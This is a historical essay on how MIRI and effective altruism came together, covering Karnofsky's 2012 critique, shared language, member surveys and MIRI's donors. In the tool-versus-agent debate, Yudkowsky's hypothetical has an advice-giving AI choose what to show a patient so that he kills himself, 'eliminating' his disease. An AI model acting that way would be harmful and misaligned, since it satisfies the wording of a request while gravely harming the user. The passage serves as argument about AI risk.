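Karnofsky also expected the theory to be irrelevant. He thought specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that earlier work on Friendliness would be useless. He considered it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem nonsensical or unimportant. Muehlhauser replied that the institute wanted a team of experts who could judge, among other things, which research would still be useful as the technology changed, and that it was not relying on one design. He added that Karnofsky's misunderstanding was common, and that the institute had probably caused it by not explaining itself clearly.

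### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky had a safer alternative in mind, the kind of program, like Google Maps, that he and Tallinn had argued about in 2011. He called it a tool, as opposed to an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool only displays it with its likely consequences.

Karnofsky argued that practically all existing software can run as a tool, and that such a program has no wants and therefore no reason to deceive anyone. A powerful tool could also help people work out how to build a safe agent. He had found almost nothing by the institute's staff on the idea. He concluded that the institute, by encouraging people to build agents, was advocating something more dangerous than ordinary software development. He thought its work would most likely not affect the risk of human extinction,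 but that any effect would be to increase it.

Yudkowsky replied that a tool sounds safe only when described in English. To present a plan usefully, the program needs a model of the user and a rule for choosing what to show him, and the rule can go wrong. In one example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program shows him a prediction that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost. The user often could not check the advice either. For example, nobody can confirm just by looking at a DNA sequence that it will produce a protein that cures cancer. Making a tool safe would therefore take much the same experts as making an agent safe. Yudkowsky also denied that tools were the natural form of software, since a car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval.

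Muehlhauser added that agents are powerful, so somebody will want one. Even if the first six teams are careful enough to build only tools, he argued, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had anticipated this argument. He doubted that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would apply Friendliness theory, so he thought the remedy was better security.

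The institute's side conceded some points. Yudkowsky accepted that tools might turn out to be the right approach, but he did not think this was so obvious that the institute had been negligent in not discussing them. He also agreed that a program that did not rewrite itself would pose one fewer problem. Muehlhauser thought a Friendly AI team might well use tools in its research.

Karnofsky then made his proposal more precise in the comments, using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an extremely general AI. Programmers would make it print its best plan instead of carrying it out, examine the plan, and adjust the program until its plans looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can only pursue goals about its own sensory input. Nobody knew how to make it pursue a goal about the outside world, such as curing a disease, so it could not represent what its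 users wanted.

### The institute's record

The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Karnofsky explained that he had to give heavy weight to the competence of the people running the institute because it was not repeating something that had worked before. He had six main complaints, and Muehlhauser answered all of them.

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| The institute had not answered basic objections clearly | Partly conceded: its arguments were often vague, but clear writing took time and money |
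| Few impressive people endorsed it | Conceded: it had not tried very hard to get endorsements |
| It avoided objective tests of its own ability | Partly conceded: it should test itself where feasible, but commercial products would be a distraction |
| Its staff believed without good evidence that they were unusually rational | Partly conceded: they were more rational than most people but had often overestimated themselves |
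| It spent most of its time on things other than AI or theory | Defended: it had first needed to find supporters, researchers and money |
| It lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080 | Conceded: at least three members of staff now checked the accounts regularly |

People had cited Thiel to Karnofsky as an impressive supporter of the institute. Karnofsky had seen no statement in which Thiel agreed with the institute's specific views, and after watching him speak at Summits, he thought Thiel disagreed with the institute because Thiel wanted innovation to go faster. He suggested that Thiel might be giving to support the Summit or to increase interest in ambitious technology. Thiel's own explanations of his giving largely confirm this.

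Karnofsky and Muehlhauser disagreed partly about what counts as evidence of rationality. Karnofsky wanted to see successful companies, prestigious prizes or wealth. Muehlhauser objected that rationality only weakly predicts success, and said that inheriting a billion dollars was a more reliable way to succeed. But he admitted that the institute's leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development".

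Yudkowsky wrote in the comments under the critique that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. He said it had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because the money was available anyway. Technology donors had therefore kept the institute going through years when, by its founder's account, it was badly run. A charity that depended on GiveWell's recommendation would probably not have had that long to improve.

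The institute did not accept every standard that GiveWell applied. Muehlhauser compared it with Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the only other organisation he thought was working as directly on the danger from AI, and argued that the two complemented each other. Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for donations. The institute's staff agreed that they should write clearly, manage money properly and show results, but they did not think they had to outdo charities in other fields, because they thought preventing extinction mattered more than anything those charities did.

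### A tiny chance of a vast benefit

Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that its weaknesses hardly mattered, because its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success made it a good investment. He rejected this as a form of Pascal's Mugging, as he had in 2010, and noted that Vassar and Yudkowsky did not accept the argument either. The staff he interviewed in 2011 had said that other people might use it on their behalf but that they did not. Muehlhauser now repeated that the institute did not rely on the argument, and said its claim was that the probability of a large impact was not tiny. On this point the institute's leaders agreed more with GiveWell than with many of their own supporters.

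In 2012 Karnofsky told donors that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than donating, though he did not want to leave it with nothing. He said that donors determined to reduce the risk of extinction could use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that lets people set money aside and recommend grants later. Muehlhauser replied that reforming the institute would be easier than starting a new one, because it already had donors, talented people and experience. He thought that if a more effective and equally flexible organisation did appear, the institute should probably close and try to pass its donors on to it.

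Not many donors seem to have taken Karnofsky's advice. Gifts to the institute rose by 51% in 2012. Some of that money must have arrived before the critique in May, and gifts might have grown faster without it, but the institute did not need GiveWell's approval to raise money.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky was still asking MIRI whether it should plan to build an AI itself or publish research for others to use, and whether it was trying to reach the right people. Three months later, in *conversation on existential risk*, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) discussed whether to focus on threats to humanity's survival or, as Karnofsky preferred, on global catastrophes in general. Yudkowsky remarked that most of what he knew of Karnofsky's opinions on the subject came from the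 Effective Altruism Summit, so the two were evidently now attending the same movement's events.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, wrote that he had once been sceptical of funding work on AI risk and effective altruist organisations but now advocated funding both. He gave a fuller account in an essay for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2007 he began to meet people such as Vassar and Carl Shulman, who told him about Yudkowsky's ideas and Bostrom's argument that preventing extinction was the most promising way to do good. In the essay he called them "pre-effective-altruists", because the term "effective altruism" was not yet in use and altruism did not seem central to the group. He associated them mainly with blog posts about rationality.

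GiveWell and the institute's circle were therefore in contact from GiveWell's first year, which counts against the hypothesis that the two movements were separate throughout. But the institute was already seven years old by then, and Karnofsky mentions no money passing between them. He found the people in that circle interesting but gave their views little weight.

For years he gave the most weight to the fact that so few experts endorsed the institute's arguments. He assumed the experts had strong counterarguments that they hadn't bothered to publish, and he guessed that one of these was based on the difference between tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he got to know more people who worked on AI. His impression was that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

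In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of AI. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it received a great deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that getting an AI's goals to match human values was a real problem. None of the researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky saw used his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 finally convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

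Technical progress also weakened Karnofsky's argument about tools. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he came to think that this might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. Modern methods had also made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers, and his idea of a tool depended on users being able to see this. He had recognised both possibilities earlier but thought them unlikely.

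The institute's part in this was mostly indirect. Karnofsky found the message of *Superintelligence* very similar to what MIRI had been arguing "without much success", though Bostrom had put it more clearly and carefully. He thought MIRI had become better run and more focused, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the danger than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. Shulman's reasoning particularly impressed him. Talking to people at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute also persuaded him that they did not rely on tiny probabilities, although MIRI's staff had already told him so in 2011. Beckstead, who had argued with him about voting in 2010, was now his colleague and housemate. Karnofsky considered his changing social circle a relatively minor influence, but people are poor judges of such things, so it may have mattered more than he thought.

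Karnofsky's account partly supports the hypothesis that effective altruism depends on the rationalists for its concern with AI. He first heard of the danger from the institute's circle, but he did not make it a priority until Bostrom's book and the reaction to it changed his view of the experts. In 2016 he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would place a larger "bet" on AI that year than on its other areas, though it would not necessarily spend more money on it. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI that August.

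GiveWell's influence on the institute is harder to establish. In 2012 Karnofsky complained that the institute's staff were spending their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. By early 2013 the institute had handed over the training, sold the Summit and turned to technical research, and in his 2016 essay Karnofsky wrote that MIRI had addressed some of his criticisms. But the institute was already spinning off its rationality training when he published his 2012 critique, and Muehlhauser said he had been working on many of the problems before then. Karnofsky probably reinforced changes that the new managers already wanted.

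In 2012 Karnofsky treated the institute as an outside charity that his readers kept asking him to evaluate. By 2016 he was using "effective altruism community" mainly for the people he had met through the institute's circle, rather than those he knew as GiveWell's donors, and he listed MIRI among the organisations "founded in this community".

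## Shared language, readers and staff

In January 2003, long before there was an effective altruism community, someone in the institute's circle wrote a web page called "EffectiveAltruism".

The title alone proves little. Two groups can independently have the same idea and choose the same phrase by chance. People can also share a movement's ideas and vocabulary without belonging to it.

### Arguments about giving, 2003 to 2009

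A user called Anand wrote the 2003 page on the wiki of SL4, the mailing list about superintelligence. A commenter later copied it into a comment on MacAskill's history of the term. Anand imagined a donor who wanted to give $1,000 to an AIDS foundation. The gift would be admirable, but if the donor knew how to do much greater and more lasting good with the same money, that would be the more altruistic choice, even if it felt less satisfying. Anand's best example was work on the singularity.

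An effective altruist would recognise Anand's argument, which compares causes by what the money will achieve and not by how the donor feels. But Anand didn't estimate what $1,000 would achieve in either case, the question GiveWell's founders later set out to answer.

The institute made a similar argument in its May 2004 bulletin. It said that intelligence determines how well people solve problems, so a safe singularity would make it much easier to treat Alzheimer's and AIDS and to solve every other humanitarian problem. On these grounds it called itself "the rare opportunity for rational philanthropy". SL4's readers, who needed little persuading, had therefore seen the institute compared with ordinary charities before GiveWell existed.

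Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruist" in May 2007, in an essay called *Scope Insensitivity*. He described an experiment in which researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88. Yudkowsky thought people were probably picturing a single exhausted bird and paying for the feeling it gave them. He concluded that anyone who wanted to be an effective altruist had to think with the part of the brain that processes the zeroes.

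He didn't recommend a charity or mention the institute. One reader replied that charities would have better incentives if donors got satisfaction from results rather than from feeling like good people. GiveWell's founders were making much the same case on the blog they had started five months earlier.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on LessWrong in the spring of 2009. "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes" argued that many causes, including the institute's, would gain if more people reasoned well. Three days later, "Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately" advised readers to make separate gifts for feeling good and for doing the most good. They should buy the warm feelings cheaply, then coldly work out which charity offered the greatest expected benefit per dollar.

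This was very close to GiveWell's approach, but Yudkowsky may not have got it from GiveWell. Early that year Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, explained GiveWell to him in a LessWrong comment, according to a reader of Kaufman's *When Did EA Start?* (2023). He evidently did not know GiveWell well, although Vassar and Karnofsky had been in touch for some time.

Similar ideas arose separately in these years. On Felicifia, the utilitarian forum, a user named Edward Miller proposed judging causes by their "Utility, Attainability, and Obscurity". About four years later, Karnofsky published a nearly identical test based on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Another former Felicifia reader thought it 90% likely that Karnofsky had never seen Miller's version. The resemblance between the institute's arguments and GiveWell's is therefore good evidence that their supporters thought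 alike, but it does little to show that either learned from the other.

### "Optimal philanthropy" and the vote of 2011

LessWrong had become a place to discuss giving by the end of 2010. That December, a user named Roko Mijic ran a contest there for the best explanation of what people would soon call effective altruism. Scott Alexander won with an essay on "efficient charity". The same month, the Singularity Institute appealed to readers interested in "optimal philanthropy". In 2011 it planned to publish the case that optimal philanthropy meant reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

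By then people could use the phrase "optimal philanthropy" for career advice from Oxford as well as for gifts to the Singularity Institute. In November 2011 a LessWrong user announced a "new website on careers for optimal philanthropy", presumably that of 80,000 Hours, which launched that month.

The Oxford groups chose their own name two weeks later. MacAskill had written to colleagues in October that they needed a word for people who tried to do as much good as possible with their lives. The usual one was "do-gooder", which he thought "sucks". A colleague sorted the suggestions into nine qualifiers, including "rational", "optimal" and "effective", nine nouns for a kind of person, including "altruist" and "philanthropist", and seven words for a group.

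The 81 pairs of nine qualifiers and nine nouns included "effective altruist", as well as "rational philanthropist" and "optimal philanthropist", which would have matched the institute's phrases. Of the fifteen names on the final ballot, seven contained "rational" or "optimal" and only two contained "effective". Michelle Hutchinson, one of the seventeen voters, preferred "Rational Altruism", and GiveWell used that phrase for a while even after the vote.

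One commenter thought MacAskill was being unfair to MIRI. Yudkowsky had used the phrase in 2007, and Toby Ord and others at Oxford had read LessWrong, so the commenter doubted that they had reinvented it independently. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that there were only so many things to call the idea and that he had been surprised to find the phrase in his old essay. He would find it more surprising if Ord had remembered it than if he hadn't. He was proud to have used it once but thought that calling him its inventor "might be giving me too much credit".

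Yudkowsky is probably right, since he had an obvious reason to claim the credit and turned it down. People who combine words from two short lists will also sometimes pick a pair that somebody else has already used. MacAskill's list of the voters includes nobody from the institute's staff.

The institute was still outside the movement a few months later, at least as one member saw it. When Kaufman asked in March 2012 what to call the movement, one of the names he had heard for it was "Optimal Philanthropy", a favourite phrase of the institute's. Yet he listed six groups and projects that belonged to the movement, including GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, and left out both the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. The list was informal, and he may not have thought of them.

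### Claiming membership

The institute had already used language that resembled effective altruism's, but in 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, began to present it as part of the movement. In June he published "Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism" on MIRI's blog. The next month, on LessWrong, he divided the movement into four focus areas: poverty, animals, the far future, and "meta" work such as comparing charities. MIRI's work fell under the far future.

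His successor, Nate Soares, asked for donations on the movement's forum. Soares (2015) described a donation to MIRI as "a very highly leveraged way to do good" and ended by thanking his readers "for being effective altruists". In its 2016 appeal on the same forum, MIRI explained why its work was useful "from an EA perspective" and invited readers to question its staff there.

Fundraisers adapt their language to their audience, so these appeals are better evidence of whom MIRI was addressing than of how its staff saw themselves. The institute appealed to transhumanists in 2004 and to LessWrong's readers in 2010. By 2015 it expected to find donors among people who called themselves effective altruists, which it could not have expected in 2010.

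Some effective altruists also came to see MIRI as one of their own. Kaufman dates the movement's start to between 2008 and 2012. He gives little weight to when organisations began, because the oldest "became EA over time instead of starting out that way". His main example is MIRI, which he writes was not recognisably effective altruist at first and had no community around it, but later became more recognisably so and developed a community.

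He overstates the second point, since the institute had SL4 and its transhumanist donors from early on. But his main claim fits the institute's own words well. The arguments of 2003 and 2004 came from people who had started with the singularity and then explained why it was a good use of money, while Muehlhauser started with doing the most good and presented AI work as one way to do it.

### Surveys of readers and members

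LessWrong's users have surveyed themselves since 2009, and they first asked about effective altruism in 2013. Of the 1,636 people who answered that year, 468 (29%) called themselves effective altruists.

One LessWrong user found the low figure ridiculous, because if the term only meant trying to be effective when doing good, the other 71% were apparently in favour of being ineffective. They more likely took the question to be about membership. One respondent agreed with the movement's philosophy but hesitated to claim the label after giving nothing to charity that year. Effective altruists gave $2,503 on average and everyone else gave $523, but some of the gap may have arisen because people who gave nothing did not call themselves effective altruists.

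LessWrong's readers did not simply adopt the institute's views either. On the same survey's question about global catastrophes, more respondents chose an engineered pandemic (23%) than unfriendly AI (14%).

The best early figures from the effective altruist side come from *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues. (Reese is the Anthis who later wrote a history of the movement.) The researchers put a questionnaire online in May 2014, and 813 respondents described themselves as effective altruists. The researchers asked them how they had first heard of the movement and, separately, what had drawn them further in. Respondents could name several sources for the second question.

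| Source | First heard of effective altruism through it | Became more involved through it |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 255 (31%) | 316 |
| Friends (the second figure includes family) | 119 (15%) | 196 |
| Giving What We Can | 82 (10%) | 180 |
| 80,000 Hours | 41 (5%) | 150 |
| GiveWell | 39 (5%) | 267 |

LessWrong had introduced more people to the movement than Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and GiveWell combined. GiveWell introduced few people but deepened many people's involvement, so some probably discovered the movement on LessWrong and then became more active through GiveWell.

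The sample was not random, and Hurford and colleagues warned that it might contain too many LessWrong readers. They had advertised the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. About 35% of respondents reached the questionnaire through LessWrong. But only a large bias would have changed the order. If the survey had reached only half as many of the people who named LessWrong, the site's share would have fallen to about 19%, still slightly ahead of friends at 17%.

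A rough check that does not depend on how they recruited people gives a similar answer. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2014 that there were between one and two thousand effective altruists. The 468 in LessWrong's own survey would have been between 23% and 47% of them. Todd may have used a stricter definition, in which case the true share was lower, but the overlap is unlikely to have been small.

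Effective altruists' priorities were still quite different from MIRI's. When Hurford and colleagues asked which causes they supported, 71% chose poverty and 41% chose the risk from AI. Respondents could choose as many causes as they liked, so the 41% includes people for whom AI was a minor concern. LessWrong's readers were more likely than other respondents to support work on existential risk, as one would expect if effective altruists had learned to worry about AI partly from the rationalists. MIRI was the fourth most popular charity, behind three that GiveWell recommended. It had 77 donors among the respondents, while the most popular, the Against Malaria Foundation, had 211.

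Fewer readers came in the other direction, at least by the time of LessWrong's 2024 survey. Only 13 people, or 5% of those who answered the question, had found LessWrong through an effective altruist site. More than four times as many had come through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The share was 7% among those who had joined in the past year, but that was three people. The survey had 279 respondents, compared with 3,083 in 2016, and the organiser had promoted it less than usual, so these figures are a rough guide.

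*2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* lists effective altruism among LessWrong's "branches and descendants". That description fits the many people who found the movement through the site, but not the movement's organisations, since GiveWell was founded two years before LessWrong.

### People in both circles

A few people connected the two groups well before 2012. Carl Shulman is the clearest case. Besides talking to Karnofsky and posting on Felicifia, he had written a paper for the Singularity Institute by 2010 on computer emulations of the human brain.

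Others moved between the groups as readers. Jonah Sinick, who entered the 2010 LessWrong contest, recalled in *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism* that people had recommended Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to him from 2008, but that he preferred algebraic number theory. He was already following GiveWell when Brian Tomasik, another Felicifia user, sent him some of Scott Alexander's posts in early 2010, which appealed to him because of what he had read at GiveWell. He then met Nick Beckstead, who later voted on the name "Centre for Effective Altruism", through LessWrong.

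LessWrong introduced newcomers to effective giving, but Sinick's route shows that it also brought together people who had become interested in it elsewhere. Anthis remembers many early members saying they had been thinking along these lines for years and were thrilled to find a community. If their memories are accurate, the movement formed partly because scattered people found one another, on LessWrong and in other places.

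The first Effective Altruism Summit, in summer 2013, brought people from both groups together. In a comment on Kaufman's post, Muehlhauser disputed the common story that effective altruists turned to the long term only later. He recalled that the long-term future was already a major theme at the summit, alongside poverty, animals and meta work. He ran MIRI at the time of the summit, so he had some interest in counting its cause among the original ones. Another commenter replied that nobody denied the concern had been there from the beginning, but that the share of the movement's money and attention it received had changed.

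Staff moved in both directions soon afterwards. Muehlhauser left MIRI for Open Philanthropy in 2015. Ryan Carey, who had helped turn Felicifia into a public forum in 2008, joined MIRI as an assistant research fellow in the following year. Neither move would have been possible in 2005, when the institute had hardly any staff and Open Philanthropy did not exist, so the lack of earlier moves is not evidence that the two groups did not know each other.

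The timing still suggests that two groups merged later rather than starting as one. Before about 2009, the only known links were a similar way of thinking and a few people who talked to one another. Between 2009 and 2012 many people read the same blogs, and from 2013 the organisations shared a name, a conference and a pool of possible recruits. But the merger was easier because some of the institute's supporters had been thinking like effective altruists since at least 2003, which cannot be explained if the two groups were wholly separate.

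Having colleagues in common did not guarantee agreement either. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's research was critical even though, according to a reader of MIRI's appeal that year, several of the staff involved had previously worked with MIRI. The reader, who shared many of the reviewers' doubts, bet Shulman $1,000 at even odds about whether the next review would be more favourable. Shulman won and had the money sent to MIRI.

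## Where MIRI's money came from after 2012

MIRI received $1.3 million in gifts in 2013 and $7.6 million in 2020, according to its tax returns on ProPublica. Open Philanthropy supplied more of the increase than anyone else, so MIRI came to rely on effective altruist money. But technology donors kept giving, and in 2021 two of them gave more than Open Philanthropy had given in all its grants to MIRI.

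### The first movement money

The first very large gift under the new name came in January 2014 from another technology entrepreneur, Jed McCaleb, who had created the Ripple payment network and the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. He gave MIRI about $500,000 in XRP, Ripple's currency. It was the largest single contribution MIRI had received, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, and it equalled 40% of the gifts MIRI reported for 2014. MIRI did not sell the currency immediately. Its return for that year shows a loss of $129,329 on asset sales, which is consistent with a fall in the price of XRP.

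Peter Thiel stopped giving around the same time. In November 2021 MIRI classed the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, a label it then used for donors who had given less than $500 since the start of 2015. His last substantial gift therefore came in 2014 or earlier, slightly before the 2015 date in the Timelines chronology.

According to the movement's survey, individual effective altruists were giving to MIRI by the spring of 2014. The earliest datable money from a movement organisation came indirectly a year later, and the amount was small. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded, ran a grants programme for AI safety research. Elon Musk contributed $10 million and Open Philanthropy $1.2 million. Soares told supporters that year that some of the grants went to MIRI's researchers. By 2021 MIRI had received $250,252 from the Future of Life Institute.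 If all of that came from the programme, and Open Philanthropy paid the same share of every grant, Open Philanthropy's part was about $27,000. MIRI's own summer drive in 2015 raised $631,957 from 263 donors, its largest total up to then.

Raising for Effective Giving, an effective altruism group that collects donations from poker players, may have started giving to MIRI slightly earlier. MIRI lists the group's total as $204,167 but does not date the gifts.

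### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy began to fund MIRI directly in August 2016 and had made five grants by early 2020.

| Award | Amount | Main stated reasons | Stated reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | MIRI's early work on the problem; a chance that its research was better than it looked | Limited progress on research that seemed unlikely to help much |
| October 2017, for three years | $3,750,000 | One expert's very positive review | Still sceptical of the research overall |
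| 2018 | $150,000 | Stipends for people retraining to work on AI safety | — |
| February 2019, for two years | $2,652,500 | A committee's combined judgment | Much as before |
| February 2020, for two years | $7,703,750 | A committee's combined judgment | Much as before |
| **Total** | **$14,756,250** | | |

#### The review of 2016

Before making the first grant, Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results, all from its "agent foundations" programme, which used mathematics to study how to design reliable AI systems. Four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics reviewed parts of the work. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme as a whole.

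Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that other lines of research were more likely to reduce the danger from AI. It thought a smart, unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the research was going well, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without longer discussions than they had time for. If that was right, their low opinion is only weak evidence about the work.

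Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave only $500,000, mainly because of these doubts. It gave that much partly because its judgment might be wrong and few people were qualified to check it. It also wanted to reward MIRI for writing in depth about aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, and to compensate the staff for the time they spent on the review. It considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community and "particularly well-aligned with our values". A funder outside the movement would probably have been less willing to support research it rated so poorly.

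MIRI could have managed without the grant. It had about $2.5 million in reserve and expected to raise between $1.6 million and $2 million from other donors that year, roughly what it planned to spend.

#### Half the budget, then more

The 2017 grant was more than seven times as large. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research as a whole, but now saw a better case that it might prove extremely valuable. It had also funded several other AI safety projects by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

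Open Philanthropy set the terms of its grant to keep MIRI from relying on a single donor. It offered $1.25 million a year, half of what MIRI conservatively expected to need, on condition that MIRI raise the other half elsewhere. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes Open Philanthropy's usual policy of not supplying more than half of an organisation's money, because doing so would make the organisation's funding "fragile".

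MIRI also raised money alongside different groups than before. None of the other nonprofits at Thiel's 2010 event was an effective altruist group. In December 2017, MIRI announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was taking part in a $1 million matching challenge with nine other groups "working in EA cause areas" (MIRI 2017).

In 2019 Open Philanthropy began letting a Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of its grants by combining the members' judgments. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) mentions no new argument for MIRI's research, and says the pros and cons looked much the same as before. A year later the committee settled on $7.7 million for MIRI. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the rest of the previous one would cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021, well above the limit of half.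 MIRI spent $14.5 million in those two years, so the forecast was accurate.

MIRI therefore relied on Open Philanthropy more heavily than the institute had relied on Thiel in 2010, when he supplied about a third of its gifts. It started 2020 with $8.6 million in net assets, enough for about 13 months at that year's rate of spending. But it had been spending only $1.65 million a year before Open Philanthropy became a donor, so the grants mostly paid for growth. Without them MIRI would probably still have existed as a much smaller organisation.

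Ben Delo, another technology donor and a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was originally going to provide $1.46 million of the 2020 grant through Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, and other funders replaced his money.

#### After 2020

Open Philanthropy seems to have given nothing for MIRI's own work since then. Its total on MIRI's donor list rose by $1,167,093 between November 2021 and April 2026, but this was probably money for AI Impacts, a research project that received some of its grants through MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave AI Impacts $50,000 in 2020, $364,893 in 2022 and $620,000 in 2023, after an earlier grant of $100,000 via MIRI. These grants total $1,134,893, about $32,000 less than the increase. The match could be partly coincidence, because it leaves out a $345,000 grant for a survey and assumes that MIRI added the two oldest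 grants to its list late.

### Gifts from cryptocurrency investors

Technology donors kept giving while Open Philanthropy was MIRI's largest funder, though the richest of them had now made their money in cryptocurrency. In mid-2017 an anonymous investor in Ethereum gave $1.01 million, which MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced as its largest donation to date. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, gave a little over $1 million before 2021, much of it in the 2017 fundraiser.

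In 2018, a second anonymous Ethereum investor, based in Canada, gave MIRI $1.02 million through a fund that offered Canadian donors a tax advantage (MIRI 2018). The fund belonged to Rethink Charity, an effective altruist organisation. Rethink Charity's *Donor Briefing 06/2018* (2018) shows that this donation made up about two-thirds of everything the fund had passed on. The investor may have been an effective altruist, or may just have wanted the tax relief.

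Cryptocurrency holders gave generously when prices were high. In the last weeks of 2018, after the market had fallen, MIRI raised $951,817 from 348 donors, and *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) attributes only about 6% of that to cryptocurrency holders.

MIRI received far more during the next boom. In May 2021, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced an anonymous gift of MKR, a token used on the Ethereum network, which MIRI had sold for $15,592,829. The donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of it a year from 2021 to 2024 and released the remaining $5.6 million in 2025. The day before the announcement, Buterin had unexpectedly given MIRI 1,050 units of Ethereum's currency, worth $4,378,159. The two gifts made up 77% of MIRI's contributions for 2021.

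MIRI has published conflicting accounts of which earlier gift came from the anonymous donor. In the announcement, MIRI said the same person had given $1.01 million in 2017. But its transparency page now lists one investor who gave "in 2018 and 2021" and a different one who gave in 2017. The two earlier gifts were almost the same size, so the donor's total is about $16.6 million either way. That is more than Open Philanthropy has given, and MIRI lists this investor first among its largest contributors. The three anonymous gifts from 2017 to 2021 total $17.6 million.

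### How much of it was movement money

Open Philanthropy is at the top of MIRI's public list of contributors because the list leaves out anonymous donors. This table shows the largest named contributors, with their totals as of April 2026, and the anonymous donor of 2021.

| Donor | Total | Movement money? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | about $16.6 million | Unknown |
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | Yes |
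| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 | On a broad definition |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | On a broad definition |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | No |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,101,000 | On a broad definition |
| EA Funds Long-Term Future Fund | $788,994 | Yes |

From 2013 to 2024, MIRI reported $59.1 million in contributions. Open Philanthropy's total is 27% of that, and the three anonymous gifts come to 30%. Gifts from Buterin and McCaleb bring the share from cryptocurrency donors to about 40%.

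Open Philanthropy's share over the whole period understates its importance in most of those years, because 44% of all the money arrived in 2021. MIRI reported $25.8 million from 2016 to 2020, and the five grants equal 57% of that if each is counted in the year it was awarded. But MIRI cannot have recorded them all that way, because the $7.63 million in contributions it reported for 2020 is less than the grant it won that February. If it recorded half of that grant in 2021, Open Philanthropy's share for the five years falls to 42%.

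Extending the period to the end of 2021 avoids this problem. Over that longer period, Open Philanthropy supplied 29% of all contributions to MIRI, or 47% excluding the two very large gifts of 2021. So it provided roughly half of MIRI's ordinary income while it was an active funder.

These figures cover one donor. A narrow definition of effective altruist money also includes Raising for Effective Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Centre for Effective Altruism managed. A broader definition adds Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the broadest adds two nonprofits concerned with threats to humanity's survival, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute.

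| What counts as movement money | 2013–2024 | 2016–2020, by date of award | 2016–2020, with half the 2020 grant moved to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy alone | 27% | 57% | 42% |
| Narrow definition | 29% | 61% | 46% |
| Also Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 34% | 65% | 50% |
| Also the two nonprofits | 37% | 69% | 54% |

The broader shares are upper limits because they include all of Tallinn's gifts up to the date of each donor list, including some from before 2013. They leave out $1.6 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to match donations in December 2025. The fund does not affect the columns for 2016 to 2020, since it was not yet on MIRI's list in November 2021. The Future of Life Institute is also missing from those two columns because it made its first grants in 2015.

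Adding Tallinn and the fund raises the share by only four or five percentage points. There is also a good reason to leave Tallinn out. He learned about the danger of AI from the institute, so counting him as a movement donor would treat one of its early supporters as evidence that it came to depend on somebody else. The same reason applies to any of the fund's money that comes from him.

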